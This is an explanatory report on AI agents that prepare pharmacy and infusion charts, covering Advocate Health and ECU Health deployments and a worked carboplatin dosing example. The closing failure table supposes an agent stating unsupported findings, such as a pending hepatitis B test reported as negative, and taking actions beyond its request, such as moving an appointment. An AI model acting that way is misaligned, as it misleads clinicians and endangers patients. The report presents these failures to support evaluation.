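# AI agents in hospital pharmacy and infusion care: how they fail, how people check them, and what evidence should come before use

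## How hospitals check drugs and infusions, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent in a hospital pharmacy is software that uses a language model to work through a patient's record in several steps and prepare material for a decision about a drug. A language model is an AI system that learns from text and produces text, including summaries and instructions to other software. Hospitals have begun to use agents before a pharmacist approves a medication order and before a patient arrives for an infusion. A medication order is a prescriber's instruction to give a patient a drug at a stated dose, route, time and frequency. An infusion delivers a drug into a vein over minutes or hours.

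Staff already look for mistakes at both points. *Effectively Managing Medications*, a summary from the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits many US hospitals, puts the reported rate at about 6.5 medication errors per 100 admissions to acute hospitals. An agent takes over part of the searching that the existing checks depend on, so its safety depends on what those checks are for and what happens to them once software has done the reading.

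### One order, from prescribing to monitoring

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, writes the manual for hospital inspectors. *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) divides the medication process into five stages: prescribing, transcribing and verifying, dispensing, administering, and monitoring.

A doctor orders vancomycin, an intravenous antibiotic, at 1 gram every 12 hours for a 70-kilogram patient who may have a bloodstream infection. The dose depends on body weight, and patients with failing kidneys need smaller or less frequent doses because the kidneys clear the drug. The doctor enters the order on a structured form in the electronic record. Clinical decision support, software that traditionally applies fixed rules, may immediately warn about a high dose or a duplicate drug.

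The order then reaches a pharmacist for order verification, the check that it is right for this patient. CMS expects the pharmacist to consider whether the treatment makes sense and whether it duplicates another drug. The pharmacist also judges the drug, dose, frequency and route, and checks for allergies, other contraindications, and interactions with other drugs, foods, laboratory tests and diseases. CMS does not list kidney function or weight separately, but the pharmacist needs both to judge a dose such as 1 gram of vancomycin.

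The pharmacist checks the latest creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and whether it is rising, and looks for a recent weight, an earlier reaction to the drug, and other medicines that strain the kidneys. CMS warns that hospitals create more chances for error when they let prescribers record weight in either pounds or kilograms. Our patient weighs 154 pounds, and anyone who reads that number as kilograms will more than double the dose. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist calls the prescriber and documents the outcome.

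Next the pharmacy prepares the bag. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes how US pharmacies scan the barcodes of the drug and diluent to check them against the order. Many can also photograph the ingredients or weigh them to confirm the amounts. At the bedside, the nurse confirms the "five rights" (patient, drug, dose, route and time), scans the bag, and starts a pump. Afterwards someone has to monitor the drug's effects. For antibiotics and anticoagulants, a hospital often makes the pharmacy responsible for dosing, and the pharmacy follows laboratory results, symptoms and the side effects the patient reports.

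The later safeguards depend heavily on verification. A barcode scan compares the bag with the order, so if the doctor ordered 2 grams because the patient's weight was in the wrong unit, the scan will still match. Shermock and colleagues call verification a crucial defence for this reason, and CMS also notes that errors can get through even when nurses strictly observe the five rights.

### Why the check comes before the dose, and when it does not

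CMS expects a pharmacist to review every order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised many parts of the CMS hospital manual but left the pharmacy sections unchanged. Accreditation surveyors using the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026) also ask pharmacy staff how they review orders before the first dose and what evidence the hospital has that these reviews take place.

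When Shermock and colleagues compared Helsinki University Hospital with US hospitals, pharmacists in Helsinki verified only certain orders, such as those for high-alert drugs, and only in some units. Nurses could give a drug before anyone in the pharmacy had looked at the order, and most verification happened afterwards. A review after the first dose can only stop later ones. In US hospitals, a nurse cannot take a routine drug from the ward's dispensing cabinet until a pharmacist has verified the order.

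The US expectation has exceptions:

- If waiting for the pharmacist could harm the patient, staff may go ahead. The hospital should look back at such cases to make sure that urgency, and not convenience, explains them.
- A licensed practitioner who personally controls the ordering, preparation and administration, as in an emergency department, may proceed without prior pharmacy review.
- When the pharmacy is closed, another qualified professional reviews the order, and a pharmacist reviews it again once the pharmacy opens.

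The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, a page of guidance for critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones), rejects any blanket practice of "auto-verifying" selected drugs, in which software approves orders by itself. It lets hospitals consider the technology where the practitioner is physically present and in control. The page uses the standards' old numbering, which the accreditor replaced in January 2026, but the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a training webinar, told hospitals that the key medication concepts had stayed the same. So a hospital may let an agent gather the evidence for a routine order, but a pharmacist still has to review the order.

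How well hospitals meet these expectations without AI is a fair baseline. In the hospital surveys that the webinar summarises, the most frequent medication finding was that staff had not given a drug as ordered (720 instances), followed by failure to clarify a concern about an order (223). These counts cover only what surveyors recorded and have no denominator, so they cannot serve as error rates. They do suggest that finding a problem in an order and resolving it with the prescriber are separate tasks, so an agent that helps staff find problems may not help them resolve those problems.

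### Two jobs that share the name "infusion charting"

Hospital staff use "infusion charting" for two jobs. In infusion chart preparation, someone gathers and checks the required orders, laboratory results, weight, treatment history and approvals before the visit. In infusion documentation, the nurse records during and after the visit what the patient received, the rate, the start and stop times, and how the patient reacted.

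A gap in preparation, such as a missing blood count, can lead a nurse to start a treatment that should have waited, while a gap in documentation leaves a false or incomplete history. The difference is clearest with titrated infusions, whose rate the nurse adjusts to the patient's response. The Joint Commission requires hospital policy to specify what such an order must contain: the drug and route, the starting rate, the size of each change, how often the nurse may make one, the maximum rate, and the clinical measure that guides the changes, such as blood pressure. Checks during preparation can confirm that the order is complete, but only documentation can show that the nurse followed it, and surveyors often find problems there. Joint Commission Perspectives (2026) lists infusions that staff titrated at the wrong rate or interval, and departures from orders with no recorded reason.

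Evidence about preparation transfers poorly to documentation, and vice versa, because preparation mostly involves reading what is already in the record, while documentation has to capture what happens in the room. The two jobs are still connected, since the record of today's infusion becomes part of the history that a person or agent reads before the next one.

### How an agent differs from a system that gives one answer

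A single-answer system returns one output for one input, then stops. For example, a pharmacist might paste in a patient's drug list and ask about interactions. Because the pharmacist supplied the whole input, they can check the answer against it.

An agent works through several steps towards a goal, choosing what to look up and using software tools. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe such systems as ones that maintain state, break a task into parts and select tools. They conclude that evaluators must test the models, data sources, tools and people together, because the model's performance alone no longer shows whether the system is reliable. This conclusion matters in a pharmacy because an agent differs in four ways from a system that gives a single answer.

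An agent chooses which records to read. For the vancomycin order, it might fetch the active drug list, the allergy table and the last creatinine, but never open the scanned letter from a kidney clinic. Every statement in its output could be true, but it would still have made an error of omission by failing to check or report something it should have.

The agent's later steps also depend on its earlier ones. If it wrongly takes 154 as the weight in kilograms, it may then correctly calculate a dose range from that weight and find that 2 grams falls inside it.

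An agent may write to the record, for example by drafting an order or a message. Even if it reasons correctly, it can fail by sending the record system a malformed request. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that agents in the tests then available often had trouble navigating linked records, and that many of their actions failed because of invalid requests. Newer models may well do better on such tests.

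Finally, the pharmacist may not be able to spot the agent's errors from its text. "No relevant interactions found" reads the same whether the agent checked all 23 of a patient's drugs or only the first ten. A reviewer needs a log of what the agent opened and which values it took to tell the difference. Ye and colleagues note that systems with several tools often lack a complete step-by-step record.

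### The arithmetic of a sequence

Suppose that preparing one chart takes twelve steps, that each comes out right 99% of the time, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all twelve are right is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886,

or about 89%. Roughly 11 charts in 100 then contain at least one error, although a test of any single step would find only one error in 100 attempts. In general, *n* independent steps of reliability *p* all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. With twelve steps at 95% the figure falls to 54%, and at 99.9% it rises to 98.8%. To get 99 charts in 100 entirely right, a hospital would need each step to fail no more than about once in 1,200 attempts.

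These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real agent. They assume independence and, implicitly, that errors are never corrected, and both assumptions are weak.

Agents and people notice some errors. A record system may reject a malformed request, and the agent then tries again. At a later step, the agent may notice that a dose makes no sense for the patient's weight and go back to check it. If agents and people fix half of all errors along the way, the effective reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the share of entirely correct charts rises from 89% to about 94%.

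Errors that share a cause are harder to catch. If a patient's weight is recorded wrongly, the dose check, the infusion rate and the comparison with the previous visit are all wrong too. Because the three results agree with one another, there is no contradiction that might prompt a correction. A second checker who independently misses one error in ten would cut the 11 faulty charts in 100 to about one, but a checker who relies on the same wrong weight would catch none of the errors that weight caused.

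Errors with a shared cause can be dangerous without making the average look worse. Suppose one patient in ten has a messy record, with results from two hospitals and an outdated drug list, and the agent gets each step right only 90% of the time on these records but makes no errors on the rest. Reliability per step is still 99% overall, and about 93% of all charts are entirely right, compared with 89% if errors were independent. But only 28% of the charts for patients with messy records are entirely right. An average over all charts would hide these patients, who may well include many of the sickest.

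The overall figure can also drop far below 89% if the 99% came from clean test records and the hospital's live data contain a fault that the test never included, such as a connection that delivers every weight from one clinic in pounds. The agent will then fail repeatedly on that clinic's patients, which multiplying 0.99 by itself does not account for.

### Levels of autonomy

The harm an error can do depends partly on what the system may do without a person. Ye and colleagues sort medical language models into four levels by what the models are allowed to do, and argue that hospitals should ask for more evidence at higher levels. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

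| Level | What the system may do | Example for the vancomycin order |
|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain general facts, with no advice about a patient | Explain what vancomycin treats |
| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract and combine facts from records | List the patient's current drugs |
| L2: decision support | Recommend something for this patient, without using tools or changing the record | Suggest a longer interval because of poor kidney function |
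| L3: supervised agent | Plan, use tools and prepare actions for a clinician's approval | Fetch the results, draft a changed order and queue it |

Agents that only read and report, such as Advocate Health's agents that prepare material for pharmacists and nurses, are hard to place on this scale. Their output is a summary, as at L1, but they plan and use tools, which the scheme reserves for L3. A hospital that classifies such an agent by its output alone may ask for too little evidence, because even an agent that writes no orders chooses what to read and takes steps that depend on earlier ones.

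At L3, Ye and colleagues confine agents to draft-and-queue, where the agent may prepare an action but only a clinician can carry it out. The argument for this design is that L2 software only gives advice, so clinicians must turn the text into orders and messages themselves, which adds work and can cause copying errors. But draft-and-queue depends on careful review, and the survey cites studies in which users of decision support accepted too much of its output, or ignored it because of alert fatigue, even when the software was reasonably accurate. If a pharmacist signs every draft without opening the record, the agent is in effect acting alone, yet the system would still count as L3.

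Pharmacy has its own scales, which measure how automated a pharmacy is. The Autonomous Pharmacy Advisory Board's *The Vision* presents five levels leading to a fully autonomous pharmacy. Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (September 2026) reported a five-level model for classifying AI-enabled pharmacy systems. It also reported a white paper's argument that generative and agentic AI may move hospitals past the fragmented manual work that has kept most of them at limited or intermediate stages of automation. The hope is that automation will lead to a medication process with error rates close to zero, but it would take separate evidence to show that a pharmacy becomes safer as it moves up the levels.

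A score on such a scale can also rise for reasons unrelated to language models. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, reported that the health system Baptist Health had moved from about 2.8 to nearly 4.0 on a five-level autonomy scale. Baptist Health scored itself. Its gain came from robots that fill, carry, sort, label and package drugs, so a pharmacy can apparently score near the top without letting any agent read patient records.

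Ye and colleagues expect that hospitals may one day move beyond draft-and-queue and let agents carry out low-risk steps under policies approved in advance, with no signature for each action. They would want an agent to act only when it can keep risk within a set limit, and to pass everything else to a person. They consider 99% accuracy on a fifth of the work better than 80% accuracy on four-fifths of it. Out of 1,000 orders, the first agent would handle 200, get about 2 wrong, and leave 800 to the pharmacists. The second would handle 800 and get about 160 wrong, and the pharmacists would not know which orders were wrong.

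## Advocate Health's agents for pharmacy and infusion preparation

Advocate Health's pharmacy agent summarises a patient's record for a pharmacist who is about to verify an order. It does not approve anything itself. Advocate, which has its headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina, is one of the largest US hospital systems. An undated profile in Becker's Hospital Review, *How a 69-hospital system approaches AI*, reports that Advocate has more than 40 uses of AI, chosen from about 225 products. There is little public information about how well the new agents work, but it is clear in outline what Advocate has delegated to them.

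### The platform

Advocate's agents run on Agent Factory, a product of Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Epic announced it at the HIMSS health-technology conference in Las Vegas (HIT Consultant, 10 March 2026). Staff build an agent on a drag-and-drop screen, without writing code. They can also give it local policies and knowledge bases (Fierce Healthcare, *HIMSS26*, 2026). A hospital can use one of about 120 existing AI features unchanged, adapt one, or build its own agent and share it with others. As of Epic's user meeting in August, only early adopters had the platform, and Epic planned to make it widely available in 2027 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026).

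Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, says in MedCity News' *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents* that new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks. That speed is much of the appeal, but it also means clinicians can be using an agent that runs on a hospital's own instructions before anyone else has tried them. Epic's tests of the underlying features cannot cover instructions the hospital wrote later.

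### When the agents went live

The conference company HLTH published the earliest dated account, *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), on 21 July. It summarizes a news story and reports that Advocate had already introduced the agents. Ten days later, Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) described Advocate as "live" with agents for inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart preparation. It referred readers to a Healthcare IT News article, probably the story that HLTH had summarized.

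On 27 August, however, Ellison (2026) wrote in *Epic's Agent Factory Is the Anti-Horizontal Play for Enterprise AI* that Advocate was still preparing to launch. Ellison gives no source, and the site labels Ellison a "Forkast mind", which suggests software wrote the piece. Epic has an interest in announcing success early, but it also knows which customers are using its product, and HLTH's earlier account agrees with Epic's. The agents were therefore very probably in use by the end of July.

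Neither Epic nor HLTH gives the agents' start date, the number of hospitals using them or the share of orders they cover. HLTH reports that Advocate stressed the importance of clinicians' feedback while introducing the agents, but gives no results from Advocate.

### What the agents read and who acts on the result

According to HLTH, the pharmacy agent reviews the patient's medical history, medications, clinical activity and progress notes, then writes a concise summary that the pharmacist uses while verifying the order. HLTH does not mention laboratory results, weight or allergies, which are the facts a pharmacist most needs for the vancomycin order. The categories it lists may include them.

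It is less clear what the infusion agents do. Epic calls their job "infusion chart prep", whereas HLTH describes agents that automate parts of infusion scheduling and send patients messages through MyChart, Epic's patient portal, to help them prepare for treatment. Much of infusion chart preparation is checking blood counts, treatment history and insurance approvals. Neither account mentions these checks, so a hospital that wants an agent for them cannot tell whether Advocate has one.

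Neither Epic nor HLTH explains whether a nurse approves each MyChart message before the patient receives it. Approval matters because a patient may simply follow the message, whereas the pharmacy summaries go to a professional who can question them. If nobody approves the messages, the infusion agents have more freedom to act than the pharmacy agent, even though their tasks have less to do with choosing the drug.

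### What "autonomous" means here

Epic calls Advocate's agents autonomous, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s UGM 2026 preview* (2026) describes Agent Factory as a platform for agents that "complete tasks autonomously". The pharmacy agent's task is to write a summary. A pharmacist then decides whether to release the order, so the hospital can still meet the CMS expectation of a review before the first dose. If the software released the order itself, a wrong decision would go straight to the staff who prepare the bag.

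ECG Management Consultants' *Don't Automate the Mess* makes the same distinction between tools that draft, summarise, suggest or flag and agents that initiate, route, complete or escalate work. By that distinction, the pharmacy agent belongs in the first group. It may still be autonomous in a narrower sense, if it starts without a request and chooses which parts of the record to open. But a fixed prompt run over a fixed set of records could produce the same kind of summary, and Epic has not said which Advocate uses. A tester would need to know, because the tester can list in advance what the software will read if the prompt is fixed, while an agent that chooses may read different things for two similar patients.

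Loose use of the word "agent" can also make Advocate look further ahead of other hospitals than it is. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, Jane Moran, the digital chief of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, says that her system has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Yet more than 300 health systems use Epic's summaries for clinicians and nurses, Fierce Healthcare reports. Judging by the published description, Advocate's pharmacy agent is more like those summaries than like the autonomous agents Moran refers to.

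### How a summary can cause harm without releasing anything

A pharmacist with a queue of orders cannot read every record in full, so a summary influences which parts they open. Suppose the vancomycin summary correctly states that the patient has a suspected bloodstream infection, has no recorded allergy and had a normal creatinine yesterday, but omits this morning's much higher creatinine. The pharmacist would have opened the laboratory results if there were no summary, but now kidney function looks normal, so they approve the dose. Draft-and-queue does not prevent this error, because the agent drafted no order and the pharmacist made the decision.

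A hypothetical example shows when a summary helps. Suppose 20 orders in 1,000 have a problem that only the record reveals, and pharmacists who read the record themselves find 14 of them. An agent's summaries include 12 of the 20 problems, and pharmacists act on every problem they see there. If they keep reading the record as carefully as before, they should also find about 70% of the other 8, for a total of nearly 18. If they read only the summaries, they find 12, two fewer than without the agent. To match the original 14, they must still read the record carefully for a little over a third of the orders whose problem the summary missed. If the summaries included 16 of the problems, pharmacists would find more than they did without the agent even if they never opened the record. The result depends on how much the summaries omit and how much of the record pharmacists still read, and Advocate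 has published neither figure.

Steering can also help, and this is Epic's best argument for summaries. Fierce Healthcare reports that 68% of users Epic surveyed said visit summaries had highlighted new patient information they would not otherwise have found. These summaries included notes from other organisations, which are easy to miss. However, the figure doesn't show how often summaries did this, and it concerns office visits rather than pharmacy. Users also can't notice what a summary left out unless they read the record as well.

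Links to the source make some errors easier to find. Sentara Health, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, looked at Epic's tools for case managers, who plan patients' care after discharge. In TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*, Sentara's chief health information officer says the tools did not give case managers good enough data in time. Sentara turned to another company, Regard, whose summaries include citations that open the original entry. A pharmacist could use such a link to see that a creatinine result was a day old, but the links would not help them find a result that the summary had left out.

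### ECU Health's results on the same platform

ECU Health, a nine-hospital system in North Carolina, has released some figures, but for agents that do different work. HLTH describes two agents. One summarises records for nurses in the transfer centre, which handles requests to move patients between hospitals. The other prepares summaries for discharge rounds, so that case managers can spend the meeting on what is keeping a patient in hospital. HLTH calls both agents "Epic-developed", but Fierce Healthcare reports that ECU built the transfer agent, so it is unclear how ECU and Epic divided the work.

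The best-known result is a saving of about 20 hours of chart review a week. HLTH and Fierce Healthcare both link the saving to the transfer centre, but HLTH attributes the figure to ECU, while Fierce Healthcare calls it an estimate and attributes it to Epic. Epic's July statement credits ECU's Jacob Parrish and links the saving to the discharge summaries instead. The transfer centre seems the more likely source, since the account from Epic's August meeting agrees with HLTH's.

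Saving 20 hours a week would free half a full-time job in a single transfer centre, but only a little over two hours per hospital if spread across discharge rounds in nine hospitals. Nobody has published how ECU or Epic made the estimate, how many records it covers, or whether it subtracts the time staff spend checking the summaries.

ECU also claims, according to HLTH, that since deployment the transfer agent has produced no hallucinations (statements that a language model makes up, with no basis in the record). The claim doesn't cover omissions, and it is hard to judge without knowing who checked, how they checked and how many summaries they compared with the full record. If ECU counted only the errors that nurses happened to report, the agent could have made some that nobody noticed.

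A pilot at Stanford shows why the two kinds of error need separate counts. For 10 weeks, an agent built by Stanford researchers gave 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit draft discharge summaries each morning (Stanford, 2026). The physicians found some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and they generally rated the summaries as low risk, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The pilot tested discharge summaries, not medication reviews, but a hospital that counted only hallucinations in it would have missed much of what the physicians found wrong.

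ECU also adjusted its discharge agent's prompt immediately after launch, because users complained that the summaries were too long. Satisfaction then improved substantially, according to HLTH. The change was sensible for readers with little time, but shorter summaries have to leave more out, and satisfaction does not measure whether the missing facts mattered. ECU has not reported whether it checked the shorter summaries for omissions.

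### The case for the agents, and the figures that are missing

Epic and the hospitals argue for agents mainly by pointing to the work of searching patient records. Andy Crowder, Advocate's chief digital officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians may spend four to six hours a day searching the record, and that AI could do this faster and have the results ready for them. He described AI as "assistive and additive" and estimated agents could take over perhaps three or four of the 20 things a team member does. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, told MedCity News that Agent Factory lets hospitals design tools around their own problems instead of accepting a vendor's solution.

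Outside advisers accept parts of this case. Adam Farren, who runs the rival record company Canvas Medical, told MedCity News that Epic was taking the right approach but that hospitals were not ready for it. He wants them to begin with narrow agents, because broad workflows leave more room for error. Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that sells help with such projects, recommends summaries as a good first use where clinicians keep final control, but calls medication a poor place to learn how to manage agents. Advocate's pharmacy agent has a narrow task, and a pharmacist makes the final decision, but it informs medication decisions, where a missed fact can injure someone.

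Epic and Advocate have published no safety figures for either the pharmacy agent or the infusion agents, nor even an estimate of time saved. The missing figures include:

- how many summaries the pharmacy agent has written, and how many of them somebody compared with the full record;
- how often a summary contained a false statement, and how often it omitted a fact that would have changed the pharmacist's decision;
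- how often pharmacists opened the underlying record, and how many problem orders they stopped, before and after the agent arrived;
- how often the infusion agents made a scheduling mistake or sent a patient a wrong message;
- how many medication errors reached patients with and without the agents.

Advocate may have some of these numbers. Crowder described a "rigorous" review of bias and accuracy before any AI product reaches a pilot, but he was speaking of Advocate's general policy. Epic offers an open-source suite for local validation and monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Lindemann says Epic expects to spend more effort on auditing and evaluating AI than on building it. But other hospitals cannot learn from results that Advocate and Epic do not share.

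### Connections to other software

On 21 October 2026, Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's own assistants and the custom agents hospitals build in Agent Factory can now find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. A day earlier, Diaz (2026) reported in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* that Epic was considering agents for routine patient visits.

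The word "launches" may overstate how soon hospitals can use Connectors. In November, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reported that Epic's recap of its developer conference describes the outgoing links as tools coming in 2027, with ready-made connectors available from March. Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software on the same timetable, but its executive did not specify which clinical functions those agents could use.

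Those functions will determine the risk. A connection that only retrieves a drug reference gives the agent another source to misread or skip. One that lets the agent submit requests in another company's system could let it act on a mistaken summary before a pharmacist has seen it. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect to their information. Each time a hospital adds a connection, it would then have to check what more an existing agent can read or do. Neither Epic nor Advocate has announced that the pharmacy or infusion agents will use Connectors.

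## One chemotherapy visit, step by step, and where an agent can go wrong

Preparing a chart for chemotherapy means applying a series of rules, many of which depend on the result of an earlier one. For example, the dose of carboplatin, a platinum-based cancer drug, depends on how well the patient's kidneys work, which can change between visits.

The invented patient in this example is 60, weighs 70 kg and has ovarian cancer. She is due at an infusion clinic on Tuesday for her fourth cycle of the cancer drugs carboplatin and paclitaxel. The clinic's agent prepares her chart on Monday evening.

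### From the treatment plan to the blood results

The agent starts with the regimen, the plan that sets out each drug, its dose and timing, and the tests the patient needs first. Software can easily use some parts of a plan but not others. Houston Methodist's *IP/OP Hyperfractionated Cyclophosphamide* (2026), a plan for multiple myeloma, has a set field for the 28-day cycle but puts the hepatitis B check in a comment, where staff fill in the date and choose positive, negative, pending or unknown. Clinics check for hepatitis B because chemotherapy can reactivate an old infection. The check requires three blood tests, so a patient with only two results, both negative, has not completed it.

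Once the agent has the current plan, it can count days to find the right cycle and day. Our patient's third cycle started a week late because her blood counts were low, so the agent has to count from the day she received the drugs, not from the original calendar. Her oncologist, not the agent, should judge whether she is well enough for a fourth cycle.

Next the agent needs a recent weight. A clinic can write rules for how old the weight may be and how large a change should prompt a new dose calculation. But a clinician has to judge whether a 6 kg gain is fluid in the abdomen, which is common in ovarian cancer. If it is, the usual kidney formula would overestimate how fast she clears the drug, because the fluid would be included in her body weight.

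The clinic accepts blood results from the previous seven days. On Monday evening, the latest creatinine result is from last Wednesday, a normal 0.8 mg/dL. On Tuesday morning, a nurse draws blood again, and the result is 1.6. Both results satisfy the seven-day rule, so the clinic also needs a rule to use the newest result, and the agent has to check for new results after Monday evening.

Blood counts also have thresholds for changing the dose. Skyscape, a drug reference for clinicians, advises keeping the carboplatin dose the same when platelets (which help blood to clot) are between 50,000 and 100,000 and neutrophils (white cells that fight infection) are between 500 and 2,000. When platelets are below 50,000 and neutrophils are below 500, it advises 75% of the previous dose. These thresholds apply to the lowest counts after the last course, so an agent that used Tuesday's recovered counts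 would apply them to the wrong counts. A patient with platelets of 40,000 and neutrophils of 1,200 fits neither description, so a clinician has to decide the dose.

### The dose calculation

The kidneys remove most of a carboplatin dose. Clinics usually estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which Omni Calculator gives for women as

filtration (mL/min) = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

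The Calvert formula then gives the dose:

dose (mg) = target exposure × (filtration + 25).

Target exposure is the area under the curve of the drug's concentration in the blood over time, and the 25 allows for carboplatin that leaves the body by other routes. *Carboplatin Dosage*, a reference page on Drugs.com, suggests targets of 4 to 6 for previously treated patients who receive carboplatin alone. Our patient's plan sets a target of 5. With Wednesday's creatinine,

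filtration = 0.85 × 80 × 70 ÷ (72 × 0.8) ≈ 82.6 mL/min

dose = 5 × (82.6 + 25) ≈ 538 mg.

With Tuesday's creatinine of 1.6, filtration halves to about 41.3 mL/min, and the dose becomes

5 × (41.3 + 25) ≈ 332 mg.

An agent that used Wednesday's result would do the arithmetic correctly but still overdose her by about 62%. By the same formula, her exposure would be about 8.1 instead of 5.

The usual safety limit, a cap on estimated filtration, would not help because our patient is below it with either creatinine result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises doctors to consider a cap when they estimate filtration from creatinine measured by the modern standardised method. The usual cap is 125 mL/min, which limits the dose to 750 mg for a target of 5. The cap works better against large errors. If the agent read her weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and used Wednesday's creatinine,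 the formulas would give about 1,034 mg without the cap and 750 mg with it. The capped dose is still 39% more than the same creatinine gives at her real weight.

Even 332 mg may not be the right dose. Cockcroft-Gault assumes a stable creatinine, but hers has doubled in six days and may still be rising. If it is, her true filtration is below 41. The Calvert formula adds further uncertainty because Calvert's studies measured filtration with a radioactive tracer, according to PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Carboplatin*, which reproduces the drug's label, whereas our clinic only estimates it. The most useful thing the agent can report is that creatinine has doubled since Wednesday and that the oncologist needs to find out why before anyone settles on a dose. An agent that calculated 332 mg but never mentioned the change would get full marks on a test that scored only the final number.

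The agent could also get the unit or the method wrong. *Carboplatin Dosage* warns that the Calvert formula gives a total in milligrams. Many other chemotherapy doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface. If the agent misread the 332 mg total as a dose per square metre, a patient with a body surface of 1.8 m² would get about 598 mg. Skyscape lists a dose of 250 mg/m² every four weeks for patients whose filtration is between 41 and 59. For her, that would be 450 mg, about a third more than the Calvert dose. An agent could cite that table accurately and still be wrong, because her plan uses the Calvert formula.

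### From lifetime limits to the pump

Doxorubicin and related drugs, unlike carboplatin and paclitaxel, have a lifetime dose limit because the damage they do to the heart accumulates. An agent can check the limit by adding up the patient's past doses, but only if it has all of them. Say a clinic's limit is 450 mg/m², and a patient has had 240 mg/m² there and another 240 mg/m² at a different hospital years ago. An agent that sees only the clinic's records would report that 210 mg/m² is still available, although the patient is already 30 mg/m² over the limit.

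The agent then checks that the plan's pre-treatment drugs have been ordered. Our patient needs medicines against nausea and, because paclitaxel often causes allergic reactions, a steroid and antihistamines. The agent can use a rule to check whether these are ordered and when she should get them. If her face flushed during the last cycle, a clinician must decide whether that was a reaction that calls for a different plan. The agent also compares the dates and drugs the insurer approved with those in the order. If the oncologist replaces carboplatin because of her kidneys, the approval may no longer cover the treatment, so the agent has to check it again.

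The pump rate is the bag's volume divided by the infusion time, so 250 mL over 30 minutes is 500 mL an hour. A nurse may have to slow or stop the pump if the patient reacts. Afterwards the nurse records what happened.

*Automation to Augmentation* (Sekkath Veedu, 2026), a set of teaching slides by an oncologist at the University of Kentucky, proposes a similar division between rules and judgement. AI would check doses, laboratory thresholds, lifetime totals, interactions and conformity with guidelines, while the pharmacist would judge what each warning means for the patient and make the final verification. The slides also propose that "only exceptions reach the pharmacist", which could endanger our patient. If both the order and the AI check used Wednesday's creatinine, the dose would match and the creatinine would look normal, so there would be no exception and the pharmacist would not see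 the order. This also seems to conflict with the proposal that the pharmacist make the final verification.

Some of what the clinic needs to know is not in the chart. Nurses at a regional campus of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Pennsylvania used to make a brief confirmation call the day before chemotherapy, and often learned of fever, diarrhoea or other side effects only when the patient arrived. According to Fox Chase Cancer Center's *Nurse-Led Protocol Reduces Infusion Cancellations, Improves Patient Care* (2026), they switched to a structured call with questions specific to each drug, and same-day cancellations fell from about 8% to 1%. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single site, but the new calls plausibly caused the drop. Our patient may have had diarrhoea since Friday, which could explain her creatinine, but an agent can't find that in the record until someone asks her.

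Questions also come up after she arrives. Castelo and Hopkins (2025), in *Evaluation of a Decentralized Infusion Pharmacist in an Oncology Infusion Clinic*, placed a pharmacist among the nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Over 20 days and 1,796 visits, the nurses asked the pharmacist 209 questions, about one for every nine visits. Castelo and Hopkins don't report how many concerned safety, but with this many questions, an agent's chart probably won't settle everything beforehand.

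### Eight ways the preparation can fail

The same visit could go wrong in at least eight ways:

| Failure | Why it happens | Example at this visit | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated input | The agent reads the record once, and the record then changes | It uses Wednesday's creatinine | The record holds a newer result than the one in the summary |
| Superseded protocol | An old version of the plan is still available | It uses a target of 6 after the oncologist has lowered it to 5 | The version date differs from that of the active plan |
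| Wrong place in the treatment sequence | The agent counts from planned dates, not from actual treatment | It ignores the one-week delay | The last recorded infusion does not fit the cycle and day |
| Confusion of daily and total dose | The plan gives one number without a clear period | It reads 24 mg of a steroid over three days as 24 mg a day | Daily dose times days exceeds the total for the course |
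| Silent omission | The agent does not find an item and does not mention it | One of the three hepatitis B tests is missing | A list of required items has a blank where an answer should be |
| Early error carried forward | Later steps reuse a wrong value | A weight in pounds distorts filtration and dose | A fresh calculation from the original entries gives a different answer |
| Statement unsupported by the record | The agent fills a gap with something plausible | It reports hepatitis B as negative while the test is pending | The source entry does not contain the claim |
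| Action beyond the request | The agent has permission to do more than its task needs | It moves the appointment when asked only to prepare the chart | The activity log contains a change that nobody asked for |

Whether a busy pharmacist or a second program would notice these signals is a separate question, which researchers test with planted errors.

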